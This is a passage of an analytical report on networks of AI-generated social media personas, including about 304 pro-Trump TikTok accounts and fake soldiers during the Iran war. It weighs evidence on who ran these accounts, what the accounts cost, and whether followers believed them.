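The newspaper began tracking AI-generated TikTok posts praising Trump in January, and had found at least 304 accounts sharing them by the time it published its article. Some had already disappeared. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and Eric Nelson of the security firm Alethea found nine more on YouTube. The total of about 325 is a minimum, since nobody outside the platforms can search them completely. None of the accounts the newspaper reviewed had an AI label.

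Most of the personas were very good-looking men and women who gazed flirtatiously at the camera while talking about abortion, the war in Iran or the singer Bad Bunny. Many appeared in military settings or dressed as immigration agents.

Each account was much smaller than Jessica Foster's, which had a million followers, though several had more than 35,000. Some posts had more than half a million views, but Hsu warns that bots may have inflated the engagement. In the autumn, Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to raise the view counts of invented stories about celebrities and Democratic candidates.

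### Signs that the accounts were linked

In three separate TikTok videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium, and a redhead at a basketball court all say that anyone who supports Trump has just made a friend. All three captions read "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!", with no space after the second comma. At least 13 accounts also had the same garbled sentence in their bios.

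Copied text is only moderate evidence of a common operator, because a stranger who pastes someone else's caption also copies any typing errors in it. Other signs are stronger. The same characters appeared on several accounts, including a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair and a blonde in braids on a farm at sunset. Some accounts followed one another. During one week that spring, ten accounts posted videos of women in fatigues telling offended viewers to keep scrolling, all with the same unnatural pauses. A rival could easily copy the line, but the matching pauses suggest that the accounts used the same recording or voice software.

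Most of the personas supposedly lived in American states, but their captions praised the "presidont" and promised to be "sharing you the truth". One platinum blonde spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two videos, on 15 January, and with an American accent the next day, probably because her operator had changed a voice setting.

Another account began in early February with a brown-eyed brunette in a car. Over the next 37 videos her appearance changed six times, and at times she had blond hair and blue eyes. Foster's operator, by contrast, kept one face for sixteen weeks. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a co-director of GRAIL, thought some operators might be making small changes to appeal to particular audiences. They might also have been testing which faces drew the most viewers.

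This evidence makes it very likely that some people each ran many accounts, but it doesn't show that one person or group ran all 304. Alethea refers to "the network" in its statement about the investigation, but Hsu describes several clusters, which could have had separate operators using similar tools. Common control can be hard to establish even for specialists. In *Pundit by Prompt*, the research firm Graphika studied YouTube channels with AI personas and recurring pro-China commentary, but could not confirm that they belonged to the same network.

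### What a few dollars per persona buys

Each of the pro-Trump posts probably cost $1 to $3 to generate, according to Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, a startup that runs large numbers of AI influencers from banks of smartphones. At that price, the 37 videos of the changing brunette cost between $37 and $111. If all 304 accounts had posted as often, the operators would have made

304 × 37 = 11,248 videos

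for roughly $11,000 to $34,000 over about ten weeks. The real total is unknown, and the estimate leaves out phones, accounts and the time needed to manage them. Lakhani also has a commercial reason to describe the work as cheap. Doublespeed advertises that one person can now do what took a team of 30 and $40,000, at a tenth of the cost. Still, these are sums that a small business could afford, so the size of the campaign does not imply a government or a wealthy donor.

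Low costs change what an operator can do about failure. Suppose that each new persona has a probability p of becoming popular and that the operator launches n of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each persona has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who makes three, as Sam did, has a 3 percent chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 304 has a 95 percent chance. If each persona's chance is only one in a thousand, the chance with 304 falls to 26 percent. The formula overstates the chances here because it treats the personas as independent, while accounts that share a script can all fail for the same reason. But it explains why an operator might prefer hundreds of careless characters to one good one.

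The operator also has less to lose. Foster's whole audience disappeared when Instagram removed her profile, while losing any one of the 304 accounts costs perhaps a hundred dollars' worth of videos. The personas are also harder to check individually, because a woman at a racetrack who says she loves God and Trump makes no claim that a reporter could look up. But the accounts repeat scripts, so once investigators have one script, they can search for the other accounts, and a platform can remove the whole batch.

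These personas also seem poorly suited to the business Foster's and Hart's operators were in. Hart sold partly because of her personality, and a persona cannot have much personality if its face changes every five videos.

### The appearance of a majority

People judge how common an opinion is partly by how many people they see expressing it. Someone who sees a farm girl, a soldier and a woman in a wheelchair all praising Trump may count three supporters, although a single operator could have made them all. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI, told Hsu that the makers were trying to "give an illusion of a consensus".

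In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned that groups of AI agents could coordinate on their own, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. The personas the press found on TikTok were much cruder. They recited scripts, and no report describes them adapting to the people they addressed.

Yoon's argument also depends on the same person seeing many of the videos, and no one has published figures on that. TikTok picks videos for each user separately, so the 304 accounts could reach mostly different audiences. Replying to other accounts' posts, an older method, avoids this problem. Alethea's *PromptPasta* describes a pro-Trump network of 2025 that worked only through written replies to posts by larger media outlets and influencers. Anyone who opened the replies could see several of its invented supporters together. However, a TikTok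 viewer who saw several of the personas might notice that they all said the same thing.

Trump himself posted a video of one of these AI-generated women, the platinum blonde, whose TikTok account had about 51,000 followers, on Truth Social, his own platform, according to *Fervent and fake*, a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star. In the video she made unfounded corruption allegations against Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor. Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia* reports that in January the president had also posted two clips from a YouTube channel of mostly AI-generated videos. The clips falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. None of these reports establishes whether he knew that AI had made the videos.

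### No similar network on the left

Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a comparable set of left-leaning accounts. AFP did find AI-generated material against Trump, including a Facebook page that showed him riding a tricycle in grubby clothes down a street full of rubbish. But those pictures mock a real politician rather than depict invented voters, and they are too absurd to pass as news photographs.

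The search may have been lopsided, because the newspaper set out to track posts that supported Trump. A similar search on the other side might find some accounts too. Even if the gap is real, it is weak evidence of motive, because someone who wanted to help Republicans and someone who thought Trump supporters were better customers would both make only pro-Trump personas. After his liberal persona failed, Sam concluded that Trump supporters were better customers.

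Zach Parkinson, the Republican National Committee's communications director, told Hsu that the committee is not involved in the accounts. He encouraged Republican campaigns to use AI but said that it was "not a silver bullet". His denial does not rule out involvement by a campaign, a donor or an enthusiastic supporter. Lakhani said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached his company, Doublespeed, and that it turned them down but many others were accepting such contracts. No published evidence connects such a contract to the 304 accounts.

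### Spam or persuasion

TikTok reviewed all 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that spammers were running them to collect engagement, and said it was removing them. TikTok's finding is important evidence because the company can see login locations, devices and other records that outsiders can't. But it released none of those records, and ordinary spam would be less embarrassing for it to find than a hidden political campaign. YouTube said it was closing channels that broke its rules on spam and deception, while Meta pointed to its disclosure rule.

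There were many signs of commercial activity. Some accounts looked like the start of romance scams, and others sold hair-removal cream or tours to China. Their operators filled out the feeds with AI-generated posts about sports, religion and entertainment. AFP found a pro-Trump persona on Instagram whose bio led to a shop selling MAGA-themed art for up to $500. Daniel Schiff, GRAIL's other co-director, told AFP that many such accounts have commercial goals, "using politics as a means rather than an end".

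Hsu writes that many of the accounts seemed intended to manipulate political opinion, but that it was difficult to tell whether they belonged to a hired content farm, a foreign operation or an experiment.

Schiff's explanation of why operators make the videos is compatible with Yoon's concern about what the videos may do, since a person who only wants to sell hair-removal cream can still fill a feed with imaginary Trump supporters. The motive matters more for what happens next, because a seller will drop politics when something else sells better, while a political operator will keep going at a loss and may save the accounts for the last week of a campaign. In the story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Joan Donovan, who thought Foster's account might change its purpose, also warned that such accounts could together become a "bot army" for propaganda. Hundreds of interchangeable personas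 would suit that purpose better than a single famous account like Foster's.

### Evidence that would separate them

Financial records would help most, as a similar case on YouTube shows. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, investigated channels that attacked Democratic politicians and had drawn more than 45 million views. Real actors read scripts that appeared to be at least partly written by AI. People close to Newsom suspected a foreign power, and researchers tracking the channels at first suspected a political group. Tani traced the channels to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate whose business was making videos go viral. One actor said the broker who paid him was Chan's company, Casgains. A casting notice offered $26 a video, and a company dashboard tracked the audiences of several channels under the label "anti-Dem".

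The motive was still in dispute. According to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026), YouTube removed 20 channels as spam, while Chan confirmed the details of the reporting but said his cause was exposing "hypocritical socialists".

How an operator acts when politics and profit conflict may reveal more than what he says. One bearded host in Tani's investigation had criticised Trump on a YouTube channel that stopped posting in May, when fewer of its videos were becoming popular. A few weeks later he appeared on a pro-Trump channel and complained about Democrats every day. Chan said his company had nothing to do with the second channel. TikTok's case would be stronger if some of the 304 accounts had earlier posted anti-Trump videos, or had dropped Trump once another subject drew more viewers.

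But accounts can also switch sides for political reasons, so switching doesn't prove a commercial motive. On 30 October 2026, four days before the midterms, Graphika's *The #Americans* described accounts on X linked to Spamouflage, a long-running influence operation tied to China. One of them had posted for Trump, against Trump and in support of the American Communist Party, because its operators were trying to discredit American democracy in general. The accounts were identifiable because some had earlier attacked Chinese dissidents, and posts in English contained the wide punctuation marks that Chinese-language keyboards produce. Four accounts with a Spamouflage history were promoting a conservative persona with 14,700 followers. China's embassy denied any interference. Darren Linvill of Clemson told Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on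 X*, that there was "no chance it tips the balance" in a real political conversation.

What an account asks of viewers can also help distinguish spammers from propagandists. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) covers at least 25 accounts that tried to bring people to protests on 25 March, which would earn a spammer nothing. In the posts that Hsu and AFP quote, the pro-Trump personas ask for follows and comments, which are useful to both spammers and propagandists.

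An operator's location alone doesn't show whether they want money or influence. When X began showing where accounts were based, some prominent MAGA accounts appeared to be run from abroad, but Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) notes that the operators may have wanted a share of X's advertising revenue. Daily Mirror (2026) reports a BBC finding that a person in Sri Lanka ran "Great British People", a Facebook page of AI-generated anti-immigration videos that was supposedly based in Yorkshire.

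The closest parallel came to light on 12 November, after the midterms, when *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) described 293 accounts that had posted 3,201 videos since August about Canada's trade war with the United States. Of these accounts, 257 were on TikTok and the rest were on Instagram. The videos had 22.1 million plays, an average of about 6,900 each. The operators took footage of real influencers and used AI to replace their voices and redraw their lips. In one video, the American creator Andrei Jikh seems to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States.

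The clearest difference from the 304 accounts is that the operators in that case had no visible way to make money. Posting dropped off during nighttime hours in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings, but Steel does not claim to know what the network was for. An operator can build an audience first and sell to it later, so three months without a product suggests but does not prove that the aim wasn't money. All 293 accounts were still active on 11 November.

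There seems to be no later study of the 304 pro-Trump accounts. TikTok's review is the only one based on internal records, and the company has not published the evidence for its conclusion.

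## AI-generated soldiers during the Iran war

Joan Donovan, the Boston University researcher who feared that AI personas could become a "bot army", gave her warning about three weeks into the war with Iran. As The Philadelphia Inquirer reported it, she thought the biggest risk was that a way of making money would become a way of waging information warfare. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI makes an invented woman cheap to create and easy to alter, and her operator can earn money from her, so many people build such accounts.
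2. Political themes help the posts reach people's feeds, so the accounts collect large audiences with a shared political outlook.
3. The operators are anonymous, so followers can't tell who is addressing them or notice if that person changes.
4. Whoever controls the accounts can therefore start sending those audiences propaganda, disinformation or wartime talking points.

Donovan left the third step unstated, but the fourth depends on it. Jessica Foster's and Emily Hart's accounts are good evidence for the first two steps. Foster's operator posted war pictures, but they showed the same woman against a new background, and her profile still led to a paid page.

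It is hard to dispute that such accounts could spread propaganda, since anyone with followers can change what they post about. The claim that operators did so during the war is stronger, and the best evidence for it would be an account that gathered followers to make money and then used them to promote one side's version of events.

### Iranian women in flight suits

In late February 2026, as the war began, new TikTok accounts started posting videos of women in flight suits or the uniforms of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the main force protecting Iran's government. The women posed in front of fighter jets with Iranian flags and said in English, "Habibi, come to Iran". "Habibi" is an Arabic endearment, and the line copies a TikTok trend in which people invite viewers to a luxurious destination. ThePrint's *Iranian women in military uniform flooding social media are AI* (2026) describes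 other clips in which women soldiers operated missiles or ate a burger while driving.

NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?*, which summarizes the BBC's findings, explains that Iran bars women from combat roles and requires them to cover their hair in public. Many of the women in the videos were bareheaded. Soch Fact Check traced one clip to a TikTok account whose bio read "Iran miltry". The TikTok post carried the platform's AI label, but users had also shared the clip on Facebook and Instagram. One detection tool estimated a 59 percent probability that the clip was AI-generated, while two models on another service gave 94 and 100 percent. The woman's missing headscarf was more useful than these scores for judging whether she was an Iranian officer.

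The evidence that the accounts were linked is strong. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* reports that most were created around February and used the same caption, about Iranians raising their voices for freedom and human rights. Several usernames were variations on "Fatimah", and others were random strings of letters. The accounts had posted only the pilot videos and other material favourable to the government. Some gained hundreds of thousands of followers within days, while others had no followers but millions of likes, which suggests the use of bots. The BBC also found near-identical names, pictures and captions.

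It is much less clear who was behind the videos. Alethea called them an apparent information operation and thought they might be part of a wider Iranian effort, but acknowledged that the accounts had too little identifying data to attribute them firmly. It suspected Iran mainly because of the timing, which is weak evidence because a war attracts people who want views as well as governments that want support. Alethea also sells the software it used to find the network, so it benefits when such campaigns look dangerous. TikTok removed 52 accounts for breaking its rules on spam, fake engagement and AI-generated content. The company said they did not appear to belong to a covert influence operation and suggested that some users were following a viral trend for views and income. TikTok had better data than Alethea but, as with the 304 pro-Trump accounts, seems not to have published any.

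The videos fit either explanation. They carried hashtags such as #WomanLifeFreedom, which Iranian protesters had used against the government since 2022. Alethea thinks the operators may have wanted to drown out the protesters or borrow their language. McKenzie Sadeghi, an Alethea analyst, told ThePrint that the videos present Iran as powerful and as "treating women fairly". But a spammer who searched for popular hashtags about Iran could have picked the same ones without knowing which side used them. That would also explain why the videos showed women who supposedly served the government breaking its headscarf law.

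Some operators may not have wanted money or instructions from Tehran. In a March article on Iranian influence operations, Mahsa Alimardani of Witness told Tuquero (2026) that accounts using AI to spread the government's narratives could belong to genuine sympathisers or to contractors. Iran's involvement in the pilot videos is therefore suspected but not proven.

Reports also differ on how many views the videos received. Alethea counted over 25 million within days, and ThePrint gave more than 10 million on 12 March. Both figures are minimums, and neither source lists the videos it included, so they may cover different sets. The larger figure does not mean that 25 million people watched. If bots supplied likes to accounts without followers, they may have supplied views too.

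Like Foster, the pilots were women in uniform whom the real armed forces could not have employed as shown. Foster's operator kept one face and one life story and sold access to her, whereas the pilots were interchangeable and no report mentions a paid page for them. The pilots' accounts were new and had never posted any other kind of content, so they were not older businesses converted into propaganda outlets. If even part of their following was real, a propagandist has little reason to wait for an account like Foster's to build an audience.

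### American soldiers in tears

The American soldiers in another set of videos were cold, frightened or grieving. PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted such clips in April. A woman surrounded by snow told her parents that she was soaked but standing her ground "to help make America great again", then asked, "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?" A man wept in front of a flag-draped coffin in a video with more than 764,000 views. Other men held up photographs of their families in clips that one page captioned as their last messages home.

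The videos had mistakes like those in Foster's pictures. In one from 12 April, a woman whose name tape was gibberish told her father that it was almost Christmas. Gregory Daddis, a historian at Texas A&M University who served in the Army for 26 years, noticed that even the women with muddy faces had "nearly perfectly waxed eyebrows". Some of the videos were labelled as AI-generated.

The accounts had about 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views in total, though an earlier version of Tuquero's article gave 24.9 million views. Either total works out to well over a hundred views per follower, so most of the audience probably came from the platforms' recommendations. Average views ranged from 628 on one account to about 466,000 on another.

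Nobody has shown how much money the operators made, or even that all of them tried to make any. Accounts like these can earn in several ways:

- Platforms pay some creators when their videos attract enough views. Facebook said that the pages PolitiFact had flagged were not in such a programme.
- An operator can sell goods. One weeping soldier told viewers to use the shop link in his bio, although the bio had no link.
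- A link can lead to fraud. A Facebook page called "Brave Marine", with 31,000 followers, linked to a site of maritime job listings, and a telephone number in the site's registration had previously appeared in fraud campaigns.

PolitiFact reported no sign that a state was involved. The requests for follows suggest that someone is running a business. The woman in the snow also praises the cause she is suffering for, and an Iranian propagandist would have little reason to write that.

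But Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* describes very similar videos as part of a pro-Iranian campaign. Cyabra, which sells detection tools, studied 47 accounts whose videos of military funerals, soldiers in distress and grieving children had drawn over 40 million views by 23 March. One account posted seven videos within a minute, apparently made from the same prompt, and other accounts then filled the comments. It is unknown whether any of these accounts were also on PolitiFact's list.

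Cyabra's evidence of automation and copying is stronger than its evidence of who ran the accounts. Its wider study found pro-Iranian hashtags and bursts of posts at fixed hours, which support the theory of a political campaign. But imitators can also produce identical dialogue, and grief attracts viewers whatever the poster's motive. Establishing Iranian control would require evidence that a profit motive doesn't explain, such as payments from Iran or logins shared with known Iranian accounts.

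One of the accounts Cyabra identified changed its subject in the way Donovan feared. It had built a large following with humorous AI-generated content featuring children, then switched abruptly to the war and gained 17 million views. Cyabra calls it a sleeper agent. The switch shows that an account can redirect an existing audience to war content, but not that a government arranged it, since an operator who makes whatever is popular would have done the same.

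The weeping soldiers asked for engagement, as Foster did in her first caption, but they appealed to pity instead of desire. Such videos can do harm even if their operators are not propagandists. Shannon Razsadin, who runs the Military Family Advisory Network, said the videos increased the anxiety of families who already faced many unknowns. Thirteen American service members had died in the war by 15 April.

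### The uses of a uniform

People were posing as soldiers to get money long before AI could generate images of soldiers. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in March, says that romance scammers, who feign love to ask for money, relied mainly on military personas because people trust service members. Some now pose as doctors, including military doctors, for the same reason. A posting abroad also helps explain why an invented person is lonely and unable to meet. Foster's operator had less need for such excuses because the paid page sold only pictures and messages, but her followers could still admire both the uniform and the woman in it.

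A uniform is just as useful in propaganda because it identifies a country without any text, so one soldier can represent a whole army. A smiling Iranian pilot beside a jet suggests that Iran is strong, and a crying American soldier suggests that the United States is losing.

A picture of a soldier can also serve as false proof of an event. In early March a senior Iranian security official claimed that Iran had captured several American soldiers, which US Central Command denied. Annie Lab (2026) then examined a video of supposedly captured American and Israeli soldiers, which its creator had labelled as AI-generated. ICT, an Israeli counter-terrorism institute, describes pro-Iranian accounts that circulated AI images of a captured Israeli pilot to support an invented report.

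Both kinds of operator get new material from a war every day, and wartime scenes are harder to check because armies keep locations secret and few civilians can read a rank badge. An Iranian propagandist could also take a clip of a frightened soldier that someone generated to gain followers and repost it with a different caption.

### Invented Americans run from Iran

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes the clearest case of foreign propaganda: 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran and targeted Americans. Meta removed them for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The accounts are not reported to have featured soldiers. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, roughly a twelfth of Foster's audience.

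The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They used these invented people to run political meme accounts, which criticised Republicans and posted about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They also tagged real journalists and politicians, hoping to work with them. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* reports that none of these approaches succeeded. A Meta spokesperson described the engagement as "meaningful but limited".

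The operators connected only through American and Canadian internet addresses to hide their location, but Meta says its investigation found links to "actors in Iran". This is better evidence than Alethea's or Cyabra's because Meta holds the account records. There is good evidence of a foreign political operation. A state likely directed it, but this has not been shown, and Meta does not name the Iranian government.

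AI had a smaller part here than in Foster's account. The operators used AI to generate some of the content, including memes, but Meta does not say that they generated the Americans' faces. They also had no obvious use for a glamorous soldier who claims to have met Putin, because an activist or a student is a more believable author of political memes and more likely to get a reply from a journalist.

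Convincing AI personas do not guarantee an audience either. A Russian network in the same report invented analysts with AI-generated portraits, matching videos and biographies, and a fake research institute that employed them. Its Instagram profiles drew about 200 followers, even though the operators spent around $6,400 on advertisements. Foster's operator gained a million followers with a simpler story and probably a much smaller budget.

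The Iranian network supports a narrower warning than Donovan's. Foreign operators did use invented people to influence Americans, which is the last step in her argument, but nothing suggests that the accounts had ever been a business, which is the first.

### Audiences that changed subject when the war began

Other Iranian accounts did switch from innocent-looking identities to war propaganda. In March, Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub identified around 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky linked to the Revolutionary Guard. Their operators had posed as Latina women in Texas and California and as people from the British Isles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) describe posts with Scottish landscapes and calls for independence from the United Kingdom. After the strikes of 28 February, the accounts switched to supporting Iran's government.

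The attribution rests partly on technical evidence. The Jerusalem Post reports that metadata connected eight of the nine Instagram accounts to Iran and that the Latina accounts posted at nearly identical times. David Agranovich, who directs Meta's work against such threats, told reporters that month that these operations often "try to build credibility first" and introduce their message later, according to The Record. He was discussing a different Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages, whose personas got little response from real users.

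These accounts show that step four is practical, because an operator who already has followers can redirect them within days. Unlike Foster's account, they had a political purpose from the start. Scottish independence and American immigration were useful subjects for Iran before the war, so the operators' aim stayed the same when they changed topics.

A commercial operator would also have to change the account's aim, or else sell the account. Accounts of this kind can be sold. Meta found that a pro-Russian network targeting France and several African countries used fake profiles that seemed to come from account farms, which create profiles in bulk. The operators also ran patriotic advertisements without political content to attract followers, then showed those followers political posts. Donovan described a similar method, except that these operators paid to gather their audience instead of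 earning it.

Others used the war to make money. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that a man in Pakistan had hacked 31 accounts and renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar the day before the strikes, then used them to post AI-generated war videos. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Tuquero that some accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war appeared to be earning money from it. No published case from the war shows an AI persona that first earned money, as Foster did, and was later used by a government.

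### X stops paying for unlabelled war videos

On 3 March, the fourth day of the war, Bier announced a rule aimed at the commercial operators. X would suspend users from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. A second offence would bring a permanent suspension. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls this X's first requirement to disclose AI content of any kind. 404 Media (2026) points out that the rule affects only payment and that users may still post the videos.

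X pays little per view. UNB's *AI-generated Iran war videos* quotes an estimate of $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, 25 million views, Alethea's figure for the Iranian pilots, would earn $200 to $300 even if every viewer were verified. But an account with a million verified views a day would make $8 to $12 daily, which could be worth an hour's work with an image generator in India, where Hart's maker said student jobs paid about a dollar an hour.

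The rule should discourage people who depend on those payments from posting unlabelled videos, and they can comply easily because labelled videos can still earn money. It does not deter operators who want influence, such as governments, because they do not need the few hundred dollars X pays. If most unlabelled war videos on X had disappeared after 3 March, that would suggest that people had been making them for the payments, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

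Most of the audience was on platforms other than X. In Cyabra's first study, TikTok accounted for 72 percent of the pro-Iranian campaign's 145 million views. UNB reported that TikTok and Meta did not answer when BBC Verify asked whether they would adopt a measure similar to X's. Even if Instagram had copied X's rule, it would hardly have affected Foster, because her war posts included still pictures and her income came from customers on another site.

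## Whether followers believed the pictures, and whether it mattered

In her warning about propaganda, Joan Donovan assumes an audience like Jessica Foster's can be influenced, and much of the coverage took that for granted. The subheading of Diaz's article said a fake soldier had "duped a million patriots", but in the text he refers more cautiously to thousands of users who left seemingly genuine comments. The Daily Beast wrote of "scores of MAGA men".

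The idea that a million MAGA supporters fell for Foster combines four claims:

1. The account's followers were real people.
2. They were Trump supporters.
3. They believed that Foster existed.
4. Her posts changed what they thought or did.

The follower count alone doesn't show whether followers believed the pictures or whether it mattered. Nobody appears to have published an audit of the followers, and outsiders can no longer examine the list because Instagram has removed the profile.

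### Who was following her

Some of Foster's admirers were almost certainly real. The best documented is a Brazilian transportation official whose verified account liked most of Foster's photos and called her "linda", Portuguese for beautiful, according to the Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The commenters who said Foster was AI were probably real people too, since a seller of fake engagement has little reason to expose a customer.

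The operator could have bought some of Foster's followers. In a study described by Fortune (2015), Italian security analysts examined more than 10 million Instagram users, bought about 20,000 fake accounts from ten vendors, and estimated that 8 percent of Instagram accounts behaved like automated spam. One seller offered 1,000 followers for $12.99. At that price, which is more than ten years old, a million would have cost about $13,000. That is far more than the $200 or so that Foster's pictures might have cost, and bought followers don't leave tips. Buying a few thousand at the start would have cost less and could have made the account look popular to real users. There is no evidence that the operator bought any followers.

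The comments are weak evidence about the followers as a whole. Foster's posts received just over 100,000 comments, so even if each came from a different follower, about nine in ten followers never commented.

Many followers probably supported Trump, given the "america first" bio and the captions. But the Post describes the commenters mainly by sex, noting that many had men in their profile photos, and gives no figures for their politics. Foster's looks and the pictures with Messi and Ronaldo could attract people with no interest in American politics. Some of the audience, such as the Brazilian official, couldn't vote in the United States.

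Press coverage presumably also brought in some followers who had just read that Foster was AI-generated and wanted to see her for themselves. At its average pace of about 9,600 new followers a day, the account would have gained roughly 130,000 in the two weeks between the first Spanish-language reports and its removal.

### How well people recognise AI-generated people and videos

No one surveyed the followers on whether they thought Foster was real. According to the AI Incident Database, users "often seemed to believe she was real". That is a reasonable impression of the comments, but a man could send a heart just because he liked the picture. Experiments with similar material are the next best evidence.

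For *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026, when Foster's account was starting to grow. Each participant saw 20 portraits, one at a time, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. Half were photographs, and ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 had generated the rest. Participants were right 85.2 percent of the time on average, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

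Pavão (2025) got a very different result in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, where 165 people judged sets of 20 images and scored 54 percent on average. Pavão had deliberately selected difficult pictures, including some from the image generator Midjourney. How well people spot AI images therefore depends heavily on which pictures the researcher, or the operator of an AI persona, decides to show.

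People also seem to find it hard to tell AI-generated videos from real ones. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues recruited 973 American adults in November 2025, the month of Foster's first video. Each watched 18 short, silent clips, nine of them made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. They classified 62.5 percent correctly, or about 11 of the 18. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim found 60 percent accuracy among 87 people who judged 36 clips. On videos generated from text alone, accuracy was only 43 percent, according to Xue and colleagues.

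These results make it plausible that many people thought Foster's first video was real footage. The participants knew that some of the material was fake and had to judge every item. Foster's followers were probably less alert, since they were scrolling through Instagram and nobody had asked them to judge what they saw.

In other ways the followers had an advantage. The participants saw isolated faces or everyday scenes, whereas Foster claimed to have met several world leaders within a few months. Her followers could also read the comments. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), which examines a Reddit forum where users discuss suspected fakes, suggests that a group can catch what individuals miss. Followers in doubt could also have asked a chatbot. The best AI models now outperform young adults at spotting fake portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language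 models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

### Differences by age and party

Older people did worse in the two larger experiments. Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and by 0.23 points among people using computers. At those rates, a 60-year-old would score about 18 points lower than a 30-year-old if both used phones, and about seven points lower if both used computers. The participants had found the test through online communities and social media, so they don't represent the general public. But the steeper decline on phones matters for accounts like Foster's, because people mostly use Instagram on phones.

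Republicans scored lower than Democrats in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, although they rated their own ability about as highly. The sample included 586 Democrats and only 260 Republicans, and the comparison of scores does not adjust for age. Republicans also overestimated their performance more than Democrats did, even after adjustment for age, education and other traits. The results don't show how either group reacts to a flattering political picture, because the clips showed things like avocado toast, wildfires and dancing.

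In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) studied what people post rather than what they believe. They ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. The detector flagged 9.2 percent of images from right-leaning accounts as AI-generated, compared with 3.9 percent from left-leaning ones.

Much of that gap arises because most right-leaning accounts were on X, where AI images were more common on both sides. On X alone the figures were 9.7 and 6.5 percent, and on Bluesky the left was slightly ahead. Posting an AI image also doesn't mean someone was fooled by it, since about half of the flagged images were non-political or harmless, such as memes.

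People other than Trump supporters also believe AI-generated political material. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* mentions a Japanese survey in which 51.5 percent of respondents believed fake content about a recent election.

The first three claims can be put together in a simple calculation:

fooled Trump supporters = followers × share who were real × share of those who supported Trump × share of those who believed in her

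Suppose that the shares were 80, 60 and 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they give

1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 240,000.

The headline figure of a million people deceived would be correct only if all three shares were 100 percent, and the comments calling Foster AI show that they weren't. Even much lower shares would mean that a very large number of people were deceived.

### The argument that followers did not care

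Diaz offers a rival explanation later in his article. He acknowledges that some people noticed the flaws in the pictures but writes that Foster's followers "didn't really care much". In his view, people now accept anything that satisfies their existing beliefs and desires, even after learning it is not real. He quotes Ara Rubyan, who wrote that for Foster's audience "the 'human' part was entirely optional".

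Rubyan also wrote that the most dangerous thing about Foster was "how badly a million people needed her to be real". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because people who need her to be real care whether she is. Neither writer cites evidence about what the followers thought.

"Not caring" could describe several kinds of follower. A follower might have known that Foster was AI-generated and enjoyed the pictures anyway, never thought about it because nothing in his feed made him ask, or suspected it and preferred not to check. Only the first kind had decided that it made no difference, and the others might have left if Instagram had clearly labeled the profile.

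Some people follow an influencer knowing that she is AI-generated. Some of Emily Hart's subscribers told her maker that they knew she was AI, and Aitana López has a large following although her makers acknowledge creating her. Watson (2026), in *An AI-generated influencer entered Alabama 'RushTok'*, describes a test by Olivia Moore, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who spent $100 on an AI-generated influencer for "RushTok", the TikTok videos about sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama. Thousands of viewers couldn't tell that the woman was fake, and some didn't mind that she was. Moore's audience had come for sorority videos, so this indifference isn't limited to MAGA audiences.

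Justine Moore, also of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote after seeing Foster's account that she was "genuinely floored" by how many men follow influencers who are clearly AI. But the men who follow these accounts may know that the influencers are AI.

However, the follower who asked Foster why she never replied presumably thought someone was there to reply. The operator also behaved as if belief mattered, leaving off the AI label and telling subscribers that Foster was "not a robot". If followers didn't care, the operator would have lost nothing by labelling the account honestly. But the operator may have misjudged them, or seen no reason to take the risk.

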